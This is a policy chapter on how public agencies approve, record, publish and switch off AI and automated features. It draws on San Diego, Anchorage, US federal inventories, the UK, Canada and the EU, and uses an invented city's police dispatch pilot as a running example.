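An agency sometimes needs a feature before its review is complete. San Diego lets staff use unapproved surveillance technology in an emergency that involves danger of death or serious injury, or imminent danger of significant property damage. Staff must immediately report the use in writing to the City Council and the board, use the technology only for the emergency and stop when it ends. They must then return the technology within 30 days unless they begin the normal review. The council can extend this deadline.

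This rule is well designed because permission ends with the emergency, so staff must act to keep the technology. It would need tighter wording for dispatch software. Someone is in danger on almost every shift at an emergency call centre, so a short-staffed manager could claim a permanent emergency. A long-standing shortage of dispatchers, like the one in Los Angeles, is serious but not sudden.

Emergencies are also when test results are least reliable. A tool that chose the right car on thousands of ordinary nights may choose badly during a flood that has closed half the roads. An emergency rule should therefore let a commander switch on a feature early if the agency has already tested it, but should not let the commander remove the limits that made it safe in the tests.

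### Expiry, renewal and refusal

A time-limited approval ends unless someone renews it, so the feature's supporters have to make their case again. In San Diego, an approved use policy stays in force until the council changes it, although the council reviews the technology every year. The council considered the plate readers early in 2026 only because its president, Joe LaCava, moved the annual review forward from December.

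The 90-day approvals in Anchorage's August draft would reveal problems sooner, but a busy council might let a useful tool lapse by accident or renew it without much thought. One-year approvals are probably long enough for most features, with a shorter period for any that act without a person's agreement.

Some changes should trigger a renewal before the scheduled date. The Government of Canada tells departments to complete a new impact assessment after a significant modification, and says they may also have to update their privacy and security assessments and legal advice. San Diego's annual reports must list updates and configuration changes that expanded or reduced what a technology can do. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board tells departments to ask the supplier if they do not know what changed, and says that leaving this to the supplier "is no longer acceptable practice". An annual list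 helps the council at renewal, but it may arrive many months after a new function came into use.

A new contract is a less reliable trigger for review. Once San Diego's council has approved a use policy, the city can sign further contracts without another public review unless a contract would expand the technology's capabilities. This avoids a hearing every time the price changes, but it also means council members cannot rely on contract renewals to bring the tool back to them.

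A refusal needs as much care as an approval. The approver should give reasons and say what new evidence would justify another request, so that the sponsor can't just take the same proposal to someone else. A refusal also has little effect if no one can enforce it. In San Diego, a person affected by a material violation can sue the city for at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater. But the claimant must first give the city 30 days to correct the violation and can recover no more than $15,000 in legal fees, so lawyers may often decline such cases.

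### Approvers for the three invented features

The table compares the invented city's choices with the approvers that the other systems would probably require.

| Feature | US memorandum | Canada's directive | San Diego | Invented city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call summaries | An accountable official | None, because probably outside | None, because probably exempt | Deputy police chief |
| Crime forecast | An accountable official | If scored voluntarily, deputy head at Level III and nobody at Level II | The council, unless exempt | The council, if the police chief recommends it |
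| Automatic dispatch | None, because it is not AI | None, because probably outside | None, because probably exempt | Police chief for a pilot, then the council |

The deputy chief approves the call summaries because that official runs both the call centre and the patrols. The approval lasts one year, provided that the call-taker's notes stay on the screen and that call-takers use the separate weapon field the reviewers recommended. If the supplier replaces the language model, the deputy chief has to decide again.

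Only the council can approve the crime forecast, because the forecast affects which neighbourhoods the police watch most closely. The police chief can refuse it before it goes to the council, and does so because it did barely better in its test than a map of last year's burglaries. That improvement is too small to justify a public argument about predictive policing. The chief sends the council the test results and the reasons for refusing, so that nobody can present the same forecast as a new idea two years later.

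Automatic dispatch needs two decisions, one by the police chief on a pilot and one by the council on permanent use. The chief answers for both callers and officers, and is the best person to judge whether the software is safe enough to try. The chief approves a 90-day pilot in one district, keeps the limits on river crossings and weapon calls, and adds a third limit requiring a dispatcher to handle any address with a duplicated street name. The chief cannot extend the pilot. The council decides whether software should permanently send armed officers without anyone's confirmation, and will have the pilot's results when it votes.

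The city also writes an emergency rule. If a disaster overwhelms the dispatchers during the pilot, the shift commander may use automatic dispatch in every district for up to 24 hours, within the same three limits, and must immediately notify the chief and the council in writing. A week later, a commander asks whether four dispatchers calling in sick on a Saturday would count as a disaster, and the chief says it would not.

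## What must be recorded when a feature is switched on

After the invented city's police chief approves the pilot of automatic dispatch, the feature stays off until the platform's administrator ticks a box. If the software later sends a car to the wrong street, an investigator will want to know whether the administrator switched on what the chief approved. The chief's signature alone can't show that, so the city keeps four records.

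| Record | What a reader can find out from it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval decision | Whether the agency allowed the use, why, and on what conditions | The chief allowed a 90-day pilot in one district, with three limits |
| Activation record | What someone switched on, when, and with which settings | The administrator switched on release 8.2 at 06:00 on 1 March |
| Use log | What the feature did in one case, and how staff responded | The software sent car 12 to a burglary, and a dispatcher recalled it after 40 seconds |
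| Public register entry | That the agency uses the tool, and roughly what for | The police are testing software that sends cars without a dispatcher's confirmation |

### Why an agency needs all four

The Small Business Administration (SBA), a US federal agency that supports small firms, had an internal list of 21 AI uses in 2024. It said on its website that it would publish a public version by December, but none appeared. *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that officials could not say why because nobody had documented the key decisions and the staff responsible had left.

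An approval doesn't prove that the live settings match what was approved. Mountain View's police had approved strict rules for sharing licence plate data, but Flock's live settings allowed sharing that broke those rules. An activation record would have given the department something to compare with the settings. Only a use log could have shown what outsiders did with the access, and Flock had kept none for the months of the nationwide searches.

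A public inventory entry doesn't reliably show what is running. The SBA's first public inventory, in March 2026, gave 2025 operational dates for seven uses of AI, but officials told GAO that none involved end users yet and that the agency's pause on AI was still in force. The federal inventory form, in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), also has no field for the software's version, its settings or the name of the approver. An administrator needs these details to undo a bad update, though most residents can do without them.

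### A minimal activation record

The invented city uses a form with nine fields. This is the entry for automatic dispatch.

| Field | What to enter | Automatic dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and version | The supplier's name for the feature and the exact release | Automatic dispatch, release 8.2 |
| Permitted purpose | The approved use, in words narrow enough to exclude others | Sending the nearest free police unit to emergency calls in the north district |
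| Settings | Every setting that changes what the feature does, with a saved copy | North district only. Cars from the caller's side of the river only. Dispatchers handle calls involving weapons and addresses with duplicated street names |
| Approver | Name, post and decision number | Police chief, decision 14 |
| Person who made the change | The person who changed the setting, or the supplier | Platform administrator, with a second login from the auditor's office |
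| Date | Day and time of activation | 1 March, 06:00 |
| Evidence relied on | The tests, and the version and settings tested | Three replays of 4,000 old calls on release 8.2, the last with all three limits |
| Review date | When someone must look again, and when permission ends | Review on 30 April. Permission ends on 30 May, 06:00 |
| Off procedure | Who switches the feature off, how, and what staff do instead | The shift commander clears the box, and dispatchers confirm every order |

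The evidence field delays the pilot by a week. The chief added the limit on duplicated street names after the second replay, so when the administrator first fills in the form, no test covers the settings about to go live. The reviewers replay another 4,000 calls with all three limits, and the software repeats none of its earlier mistakes.

The release number may not be enough to identify the software, because a cloud supplier can replace a language model without changing the number. The agency should therefore ask for the model's name and record that too.

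If the supplier switches a feature on without permission, the agency should still open a record. It lists the supplier as having made the change, adds the date staff found out, and leaves the approver blank. Staff can later find these features by searching for blank approvers. An emergency activation also needs its own record, even if the shift commander can't write it until the next morning.

Agencies disagree about how much one entry should cover. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had a tool that helped select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later used it to choose audits for suspected non-compliance, and the IRS listed all three uses in a single entry. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS's inventory, argues that each use should have had its own entry because each has its own start date, risks and benefits. IRS officials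 replied that the uses had a similar goal. They made much the same argument for an entry that combined a program that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about the code, although the two tools run independently.

The IRS's approach saves paperwork and may be good enough for a public list, but GAO's is better for activation records. If staff can switch off one use while another stays on, each use needs its own record, or nobody can tell from the file which one is running.

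### Use logs and AI-drafted police reports

Axon's Draft One, the report-writing tool described earlier, shows what an agency can lose by keeping only the finished document. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its original draft, which was lost once an officer had edited it, pasted it into the department's records system and closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager had said that the company designed the tool this way to avoid creating more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors.

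If the original draft isn't kept, nobody can check whether a false sentence in a police report came from Draft One or from the officer. The software might reverse what a witness said, as it did in the Australian test, and the officer might miss the mistake. An officer who invented the sentence could also blame the software. Axon's reason for not keeping drafts has some basis, because defence lawyers can ask for drafts that exist and police departments don't usually keep an officer's own half-finished sentences. But officers can explain in court where a false sentence came from if they wrote it themselves.

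The department also loses an easy way to evaluate the tool. Comparing first drafts with final reports would show how often officers correct the software and what kinds of mistake they fix. If most reports are identical to their drafts, either the drafts are very good or the officers aren't reading them, and a supervisor could check a few against the video to find out which.

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio it drew on. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm its contents. The law does not require the audit trail to include the software version, so a department would need to record the version as well if it wanted to know whether an update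 had made the drafts worse.

US federal agencies have more freedom to delete drafts. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an August 2026 memorandum from the National Archives, allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. Rough drafts that nobody circulated may not count as records. An agency could therefore lawfully delete an investigator's AI draft on the day the final report is ready, unless another rule, such as a court's disclosure rule, requires the agency to keep it.

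NARA takes a similar approach to logs of what employees ask an AI system and what it replies. Such a log becomes a federal record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation, but not if it just stays in the AI system. This is a reasonable way to avoid archiving every trivial query, but it works badly for a tool that affects the public, because the log may be gone by the time someone opens an investigation. The agency should set a minimum period for keeping these logs before it switches the feature on.

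The required log contents depend on the tool. For automatic dispatch, the log must include the position of every free car at the moment of the order, since an investigator can't otherwise reconstruct why the software chose one of them. For call summaries, it must include the text that officers saw, even if the call-taker later corrected it. Each log entry should also include the number of the activation record, so that an investigator can trace a bad dispatch to the settings in force at the time.

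Logs also create a privacy risk, because they contain names, addresses and accounts of distressing events. The invented city keeps each log as long as it keeps the record of the related call, then deletes both.

### Four public registers

Governments have taken different views of which tools the public should be able to look up.

| Register | Who must contribute | Main limits on what the public sees |
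|---|---|---|
| US federal AI inventory | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and intelligence bodies | Little detail on common commercial uses, and no entry for some sensitive ones |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Government departments, and the public bodies attached to them that serve or deal with the public | Only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public |
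| Canada's AI register and published impact assessments | Federal institutions | Detailed assessments only for tools that the directive covers |
| EU database | Suppliers of high-risk AI, and the public bodies that use it | No public access to entries on law enforcement, migration and border control |

For the US inventory, agencies must list AI uses that are in development, being piloted, in operation or retired since the previous inventory, whether the AI is a separate product or part of another system. But OMB lets them report 20 common uses collectively, without details of each, including summarising a long report, transcribing an interview and writing the first draft of a document. An agency must still list such a use individually if it is high-impact. A summary button in an office package would therefore get its own entry only if the agency had already recognised that officials were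 using it for a high-impact purpose.

The British standard applies to "algorithmic tools", a wider term than AI, so a simple program such as automatic dispatch could qualify. Published records cover the supercomputer that produces the Met Office's weather forecasts and a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in July 2025 that the standard is only recommended for public authorities outside central government, and that it covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public (Clark, 2025, *Public Sector*). When an MP later asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, pointed to these records. They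 are not a full register, because they leave out AI that neither significantly influences decisions nor deals with the public.

Canada publishes the scored assessments described earlier, and in November 2025 it added a register of more than 400 AI systems. The register is better for finding out that a system exists, but an assessment contains much more that a reader can challenge.

Under the EU's AI Act, a public body must register its use of most high-risk systems in an EU database before that use begins, and may not use a system that the supplier has not registered. The Act lists emergency dispatch under essential services rather than law enforcement, so police dispatch software would probably have a public entry, while a tool that scores suspects would go in the database's restricted section. Nobody can yet measure how complete the database is, because the rules for these high-risk uses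 don't apply until December 2027.

### How complete the registers are

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculated a rise of 105 per cent, from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the rise at nearly 70 per cent, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. The two articles apparently used different versions of the 2024 count. GovExec counted 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted 41.

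Neither percentage measures the growth of AI in government. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research projects it had previously left out. Tracking a single tool from year to year is also difficult. OMB requires a permanent identifier for each use, but not every agency maintains these identifiers, and agencies may delete them from the version they publish.

A long inventory can still omit tools, and an auditor can find the omissions only by looking for tools outside it. GAO did this at the IRS, whose internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether those tools were running.

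Many entries were also late. The IRS had begun 43 of its uses before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022 it started work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, and it listed the tool in June 2025.

The IRS's inventory left out some tools altogether. One was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric methods. Officials told GAO they hadn't known ID.me was using AI. Also missing were several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. GAO suggested searching existing contracts for signs of AI. Procurement staff objected that a contract often describes the result the agency wants rather than the technology, but an official who had tried such searches thought they were feasible.

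In early 2025, the IRS suspended its quality checks on entries because it had lost staff. Officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none, and they were right, because the people in charge of AI can at least learn from a bare name that a tool exists. But someone has to complete the entry later. The IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, including one for a full quality check.

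The SBA's problems continued after its first inventory. In September 2026 its inspector general reported that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the list, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Even if the managers were right, the pilot should have been listed, because agencies must also list pilots that are not high-impact.

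Entries for the riskiest tools often lack detail. About 12 per cent of the uses reported for 2025 were high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally by AI Analytics, found that for each required safeguard, such as testing or appeals, roughly seven in ten agencies had published nothing. This does not show that they broke the rules, because some may have no high-impact uses and OMB requires these answers only for high-impact tools in full operation. But the public can't tell whether an agency lacks a safeguard or just hasn't reported it.

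Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although such uses are presumed to be under OMB's policy. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". She could criticise it because the agencies had published their reasons, which is a good argument for having a register even when its entries are poor.

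Compliance was low at first but has probably improved. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory. In an earlier review of 23 agencies, GAO recommended that 15 correct or complete theirs.

The British figures are harder to interpret because ministers have given inconsistent totals. Clark said in July 2025 that the government had published over 70 records. Four months later Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave the total as "over 36". The lower figure may be out of date, because Data in Government had announced a recent batch of 36 records in May 2025, 26 from central government and ten from devolved and local bodies.

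The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The government had also met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every qualifying tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments. It also excluded any tool that a department had failed to identify, so a less thorough search would have made the target easier to meet.

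A published document is of limited use if people can't find it. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were hard to find or contained little useful information.

### Sensitive entries

Agencies have good reasons to keep some details private. For example, a person who knows which facts raise a fraud score can avoid them. OMB therefore lets agencies withhold information that the law protects, but they must publish the rest of the entry. They may not withhold a use to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. If a withheld use has a waiver, the agency must still include it in a published count.

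Secrecy inside an agency can do more damage than secrecy towards the public, because the officials who check that high-impact tools have safeguards can't check tools they don't know about. IRS criminal investigators said they might have left tools out of the internal inventory because listing them would have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main internal inventory and a detailed one in a separate, restricted inventory. This should work as long as at least one auditor can read both. Someone should also review each restriction every year, because a tool that was secret during one investigation may be widely known by the next.

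The invented city publishes nearly all of its activation record for automatic dispatch, including the three limits, because residents should know when a person still decides. It withholds the saved copy of the settings, which contains staff login names and network addresses.

### Comparing approved settings with live ones

For high-impact AI, the Office of Management and Budget requires monitoring that can detect changes to a system after deployment. An auditor can do much of this by exporting the live settings, comparing them with the saved copy in the activation record, and looking for an approval that explains each difference. The auditor also compares the activation record with the approval decision, since an administrator may have misread the conditions and then accurately recorded the wrong settings.

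Auditors should check the activation records against the active features, and should also list every active feature and look for its record. An auditor who starts only from the records will miss any feature that has no record.

Frequent checks limit how long an unauthorised change can last. If such changes happen at random times and the auditor checks every *T* days, a change that nobody reverses will last *T* ÷ 2 days on average before the auditor finds it. That is about two weeks with monthly checks and six months with annual ones.

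Even regular checks miss a setting that someone switches on and off again between checks. An audit in December 2024 would have missed Flock's nationwide search, which had ended the month before. The agency also needs a history of every change, including changes by the supplier, and should ask for one in the contract.

Some settings don't appear in any export because the supplier controls them from its own computers, so the auditor has to test what the software does. In Mountain View, the police could have run such a test by asking an agency outside California to search for a department car that had just driven past one of the cameras.

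Three weeks into the invented city's pilot, an auditor makes the first comparison of the system with its record. The three limits match, and a test call about a man with a knife goes to a dispatcher, as it should. The version number doesn't match, because the supplier installed release 8.3 the week before. The release notes list no change to automatic dispatch, but the reviewers replay the old calls, get the same results and update the record.

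The exported settings for the call summaries also look correct, but the auditor walks round the dispatch room and finds two screens with no call-taker's notes beside the summary. Release 8.3 let each user hide the notes, and two dispatchers had done so to make room for the map. The export missed this because it leaves out personal preferences. Under the city's rules, hiding the notes moves the summaries from the medium class to the high one. The administrator restores the notes that afternoon and asks the supplier to lock the option.

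## Switching off one feature while the rest keeps working

The activation record for automatic dispatch ends with an off procedure, in which the shift commander clears a checkbox and dispatchers then confirm every order. This works only if nothing else on the platform depends on automatic dispatch. A feature is separable if staff can switch it off and every function the agency keeps still works. Agencies often assume a feature is separable because it has its own switch, then find when they turn it off that other functions stop working.

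### Legal duties to stop a feature

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum covers "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI", so an agency whose high-impact use doesn't comply has to "safely discontinue" only that functionality. For example, it could stop the part of a benefits system that scores applicants and keep the part that pays them. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards, so this duty is already in force.

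The words "reliant on" extend the rule to ordinary software that depends on AI output. If a forecast sets the order of a list, the list relies on AI even though the sorting is done by ordinary software. An agency that has to stop the forecast may have to stop the list too, unless it can sort the list another way.

The memorandum does not define "safely", but it requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The sensible reading is that an agency should write the plan before it switches the feature on. Stopping a dispatch tool when nobody is ready to take over would end the breach but could leave callers without help.

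Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk uses, this one is not yet in force. The article does not expressly require the rest of the product to keep working, so a supplier might argue that a button that stops the entire platform is enough. A buyer should ask for a contract term that lets it switch off one feature without stopping the others.

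Local rules can also depend on whether a tool can be switched off separately. Alaska News reported that the Anchorage Assembly can keep a surveillance tool suspended until it finds that the agency has fixed the violation. Members would probably hesitate to use this power if police could stop the tool only by closing the whole crime centre.

### Five layers at which a feature can stop

| Layer | What stops | What keeps running | Main weakness |
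|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The feature, for everyone | Everything the agency still pays for | A bundled feature may have no licence of its own |
| Organisation-wide setting | The feature, for everyone | Functions that don't need its output | An update or the supplier can reverse it |
| User role | Access for some staff | The feature itself, in the background | Other functions may still read its output |
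| Workflow rule | The action that follows from the output | The feature and its output | Staff still see the output and may follow it |
| Network connection | Anything that needs the supplier's servers | Functions that work on the agency's own machines | The same connection may carry functions the agency wants |

Removing a feature from a user role may not switch it off, though agencies often assume it does. If the invented city hid the crime forecast from supervisors, the software could still calculate it and pass it to other parts of the platform. A role limit is more useful when the agency wants a few people to keep the feature. According to Alaska News, Anchorage police told the Assembly in August 2026 that fewer than ten employees could search past plate-reader records and that the system logged every search. Other officers can still receive alerts about wanted vehicles.

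A workflow rule can make a feature recommend actions instead of taking them. With automatic dispatch, the rule would hold each order until a dispatcher confirmed it. This works well when the software is occasionally wrong, because dispatchers still get its suggestions, but poorly when it is usually wrong.

An agency can also block a feature at the connection between two systems. The August draft from the Anchorage Assembly would have barred the city from taking live video from a private camera that could read number plates, unless the owner disabled plate reading for the city's feed. A shop could have kept reading plates in its own car park without giving the police another plate reader.

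The right place to switch off a feature depends on why the agency wants to stop it. If one employee misuses it, changing that person's user role is enough. If the feature sends confidential records to a supplier, hiding the results from staff doesn't stop the transfer, so the agency needs to use the organisation-wide setting or a network block. The agency should test a block first, because some software freezes when it loses its connection, and some stores the data and sends it when the connection returns.

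### The two controls in CGI Advantage

CGI, a technology company, sells governments a finance and administration product called Advantage. *Transaction Summary*, a page of the product's documentation, describes a feature that uses generative AI to summarise a transaction when a user asks. The feature is off by default. An administrator has to enable it on a central AI dashboard, and someone also has to enable it for each type of transaction.

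The feature runs only when both the central control and the transaction type's own control are on, so clearing either one stops it. An agency could stop summaries of payments and keep summaries of purchase orders, or clear the central control and stop them all. Someone who later restored the central control would bring back summaries for every transaction type whose own control was still on. An agency that wants a permanent stop should therefore clear the individual controls too.

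Advantage does not yet let an administrator switch summaries off for a single user. CGI plans to add this in a later release. Until then, an agency that wants trainees to learn to read the transactions themselves would have to tell them not to use the summaries.

A separate page in Advantage holds the prompts, the written instructions that control how the language model writes each summary. An administrator could change every summary by editing the prompts, without touching either switch, so the activation record should include a copy of the prompts as well as the position of each switch.

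The summaries can probably be switched off without affecting the rest of the system. They appear only when a user asks for one, and the user can read the transaction instead. An agency should still check whether staff have started pasting summaries into approval forms, because the forms would then depend on the summaries.

### The European Parliament's devices

CGI's customers start with the feature off, but in February 2026 the European Parliament had to switch off AI features that came built into the work devices of its members and their staff. According to Politico's report *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, the Parliament's technical support desk explained in an internal email that some of these features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself. The desk was still assessing how much data reached the suppliers, and considered it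 "safer to keep such features disabled" until it knew.

The European Parliament disabled AI functions on lawmakers' devices, including writing assistants, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Briefly's digest of that article, under the same title, noted that email and calendar applications kept working. The Parliament's cybersecurity and data protection teams had recommended disabling the functions, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns*. OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) recorded the move as a precaution, with no reported harm.

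Switching the feature off before the assessment was complete was reasonable because it caused little disruption, since members can still write emails without a writing assistant. Acting that quickly would be much riskier with software that routes ambulances, where the agency has to compare the danger of leaving the feature on with the danger of a sudden change.

Disabling the features was probably simpler than blocking their connections to the supplier's servers, and easier to reverse. The Parliament was concerned about data leaving the device, so it could have blocked those connections and left any local functions running. But a supplier may use the same servers for its AI features and its email, so a block could have stopped both.

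The Parliament declined to tell Politico which features it had disabled, possibly for security reasons. But its staff need the list to tell whether a button that appears after an update should be there. According to the email, the features were still changing and spreading to more devices, so the support desk would have to repeat its check.

Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* described the switch-off as temporary. An agency that temporarily switches off a feature should name the evidence that would allow it to be switched back on and the person who will review it. Otherwise the feature may stay off for years because nobody is responsible for reviewing the decision, or return because someone assumes the problem has gone away.

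### A dependency test

A feature is separable if none of the functions the agency keeps depend on its output, directly or through other functions. To test this, an administrator lists the platform's functions and draws an arrow from one to another whenever the second can't work without the first. The feature is not separable if a path of arrows leads from it to any function the agency is keeping.

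The invented city needs this test in April, when the supplier installs release 8.4. The police chief refused the crime forecast, so the administrator has left it off. In the new release, the forecast orders the patrol queue, a list of areas that need a police car, which supervisors used to order by hand. When a car finishes a job, the platform gives it the first area in the queue and marks it as available. The dispatch screen offers only available cars.

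The arrows now run like this:

crime forecast → patrol queue → dispatch

The administrator switches off the forecast in a test copy of the platform and finds that dispatch can't work without it, even though nobody in the dispatch room looks at it. Without the forecast, the queue has no order, so cars that finish a job never become available again. After two simulated hours, dispatchers can choose from only 3 of the city's 14 cars.

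The supplier fixes the problem by adding a default order. If there is no forecast, the queue ranks areas by the time since a police car last patrolled them. The queue no longer depends on the forecast, so the first arrow disappears. The administrator repeats the test, and all 14 cars return to the screen after each job.

The supplier had first offered to reuse the last forecast as the default. The software would have kept working, but patrols would still have followed a forecast that the chief had refused, and it would have become more out of date every week. A default should not depend on the feature it replaces, or on that feature's old output. Placing police cars by time since the last patrol may be crude, but residents can understand it and supervisors can overrule it.

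Testing features by switching them off one at a time can miss cases where at least one of two features must stay on. Officers in the invented city need some account of a call before they arrive, so the city can switch off either the summary or the call-taker's notes, but not both. A release with 21 changes, like Oracle's, has 210 possible pairs and more than two million possible combinations of settings. Nobody can test every combination, so an administrator should concentrate on pairs of features that do similar jobs.

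Some dependencies come from how people work, and no supplier's diagram shows them. If call-takers write shorter notes because they trust the software to summarise the call, officers gradually start to depend on the summaries. The administrator can look for this by comparing the length of the notes before and after the summaries were switched on.

### The shutdown sequence

An agency that has time to plan should stop a feature in this order:

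1. Warn the people who use the feature and anyone who reads its output in another system.
2. Start the fallback procedure, the manual or simpler method that staff use when the feature is off.
3. Switch the feature off, and record who did it and when.
4. Test every function the agency is keeping.
5. Find the outputs already stored and decide what to do with them.
6. Check the settings and the retained functions again after the next update.

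The fallback starts before the switch-off so that no work is missed. During a short overlap, a dispatcher and the software may each send a car to the same burglary, which is wasteful but much better than sending none. If the feature is already causing harm, for example by sending cars to the wrong addresses, the shift commander should switch it off first and warn people immediately afterwards. The fallback therefore has to be ready day and night.

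Switching a feature off should also require less authority than switching it on. In the invented city, activating automatic dispatch requires a second login from the auditor's office, but the shift commander can clear the box alone. Stopping the feature unnecessarily gives the dispatchers some extra work, but if the commander has to wait for an auditor to answer the phone, the software may repeat a mistake several times.

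The city's pilot ends on 30 May, before the council has voted on permanent use. The administrator warns the dispatchers and patrol supervisors a week ahead. At 05:30 an extra dispatcher starts confirming orders at the north district desk, and at 06:00 the commander unticks the box. Three cars are still driving to calls on the software's orders. Unticking the box does not recall the cars, so the extra dispatcher takes over each call by radio.

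The commander then tries the functions the city is keeping. Staff can still log a call, choose a car, send it and recall it. But the alarm that sounds when a car does not acknowledge its order has stopped working, because the supplier had built it into automatic dispatch. Testing had missed this because the test copy had no real officers who could fail to acknowledge an order. Dispatchers check each car by radio for the nine days the supplier takes to separate the alarm from automatic dispatch.

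Stored outputs, such as summaries in case files, remain after a feature is switched off and are easy to forget. Staff may also have copied them into emails and court papers. Deleting them could destroy evidence of what officials knew when they made a decision. It is usually better to keep them for as long as the related record is kept, mark them with the feature's version, and stop other functions from using them as current information.

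If the agency stopped the feature because it was faulty, it also has to review earlier decisions that used it. The use log can list every case where the faulty version produced an output, so staff can start with the decisions that hurt someone and can still be reversed. People who have a right to human review or an appeal can't easily use it unless the agency tells them that the software was faulty.

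In June, release 8.5 leaves the box for automatic dispatch unticked but changes the patrol queue's default order back to "forecast". The administrator notices this the next morning while following the sixth step, which is to compare the new settings with the copy from the night before, but two cars have already dropped off the dispatch screen.

### Features that nobody can remove

Some features have no switch, or have one that also stops something the agency needs. The agency can then look for the smallest group of functions that includes the feature and can be switched off together. Suppose the supplier adds a line to each call summary estimating how likely the caller is to be violent, and the city can't remove only that line. It can switch off the summaries and go back to the call-taker's notes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how useful the other functions in the group are.

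Anchorage wrote a rule for the case in which a city wants to keep the rest of the product. In April 2023 its Assembly passed an ordinance, proposed by the member Joey Sweet, that limited the city's use of facial recognition, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage Assembly heavily limits city use of facial recognition technology* (2023). A complete ban on possessing the technology would have caught a great deal of ordinary equipment, so Anchorage Assembly's *AO No. 2023-35(S-1)* (2023) lets the city hold it if six conditions are all met:

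- It is an off-the-shelf capability that comes bundled with software or stored on a device.
- The product's other functions are necessary or beneficial to the city's work.
- The city did not acquire the product for facial recognition.
- Nobody can delete the capability from the product.
- The city does not use it.
- The department tells the Assembly about it when seeking to acquire the product.

The second condition excludes very little, since a department is unlikely to ask for a product with no beneficial functions. The fourth and sixth have more effect, because the fourth stops a department from keeping facial recognition for convenience when the supplier can delete it, and the sixth lets members learn about the feature while they can still refuse the purchase.

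The conditions work less well when an update adds the capability. A department can't disclose in 2023 what a supplier adds in 2026, so on a strict reading it would fail the sixth condition and hold the software unlawfully. A court might accept prompt disclosure after the update, but the ordinance does not provide for it. A city that copies these conditions should require disclosure within a few days of discovering the capability.

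The 2023 rule also does not require anyone to disable a capability that can't be deleted, although many products allow disabling but not deletion. The sponsors of the August 2026 draft tried to close this gap for surveillance technology in general. The Assembly rewrote its surveillance rules that November, so the six conditions may have changed.

Under another clause of the ordinance, an employee who is shown a face match by bundled software has not broken the rule if staff did not request the match and they log it for the city's annual report. This gives staff a reason to report the software's behaviour instead of hiding it. A person subjected to unlawful face surveillance can recover at least $1,000 per violation or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

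### Non-use rules and replacement

An agency can ban the use of a feature at almost no cost, and the ban can take effect the same day. The agency keeps the functions it bought the product for, and staff don't have to learn a new system. Replacing the product can take a year or more, and mistakes in moving old records can cause harm. The new supplier may also bundle the same feature.

A rule that tells staff not to use a feature doesn't stop the software from running it. If a camera system measures every face in view and stores the results, the city still has a database of faces, even if staff are told not to search it. The supplier, a future police chief or a court could use it. Some outputs, such as a warning that a caller is probably violent, are also hard for officers to ignore once they are on the screen, even if a manual tells them to.

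The August draft from the Anchorage Assembly argued that written policies were not enough. It cited places where other agencies had searched plate-reader data without local authorisation, in several cases despite a policy prohibiting it. These examples show that such policies can fail, but not how often, because nobody reports the times when staff followed them. Mountain View's experience supports the same conclusion.

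A rule telling staff not to use a feature is enough if the feature runs only on request and the product logs every request where auditors can read it. Facial recognition that runs only when an officer uploads a photograph could meet that standard. If the feature runs automatically on sensitive data and the supplier won't disable it, the agency should replace the product, or at least refuse to renew the contract.

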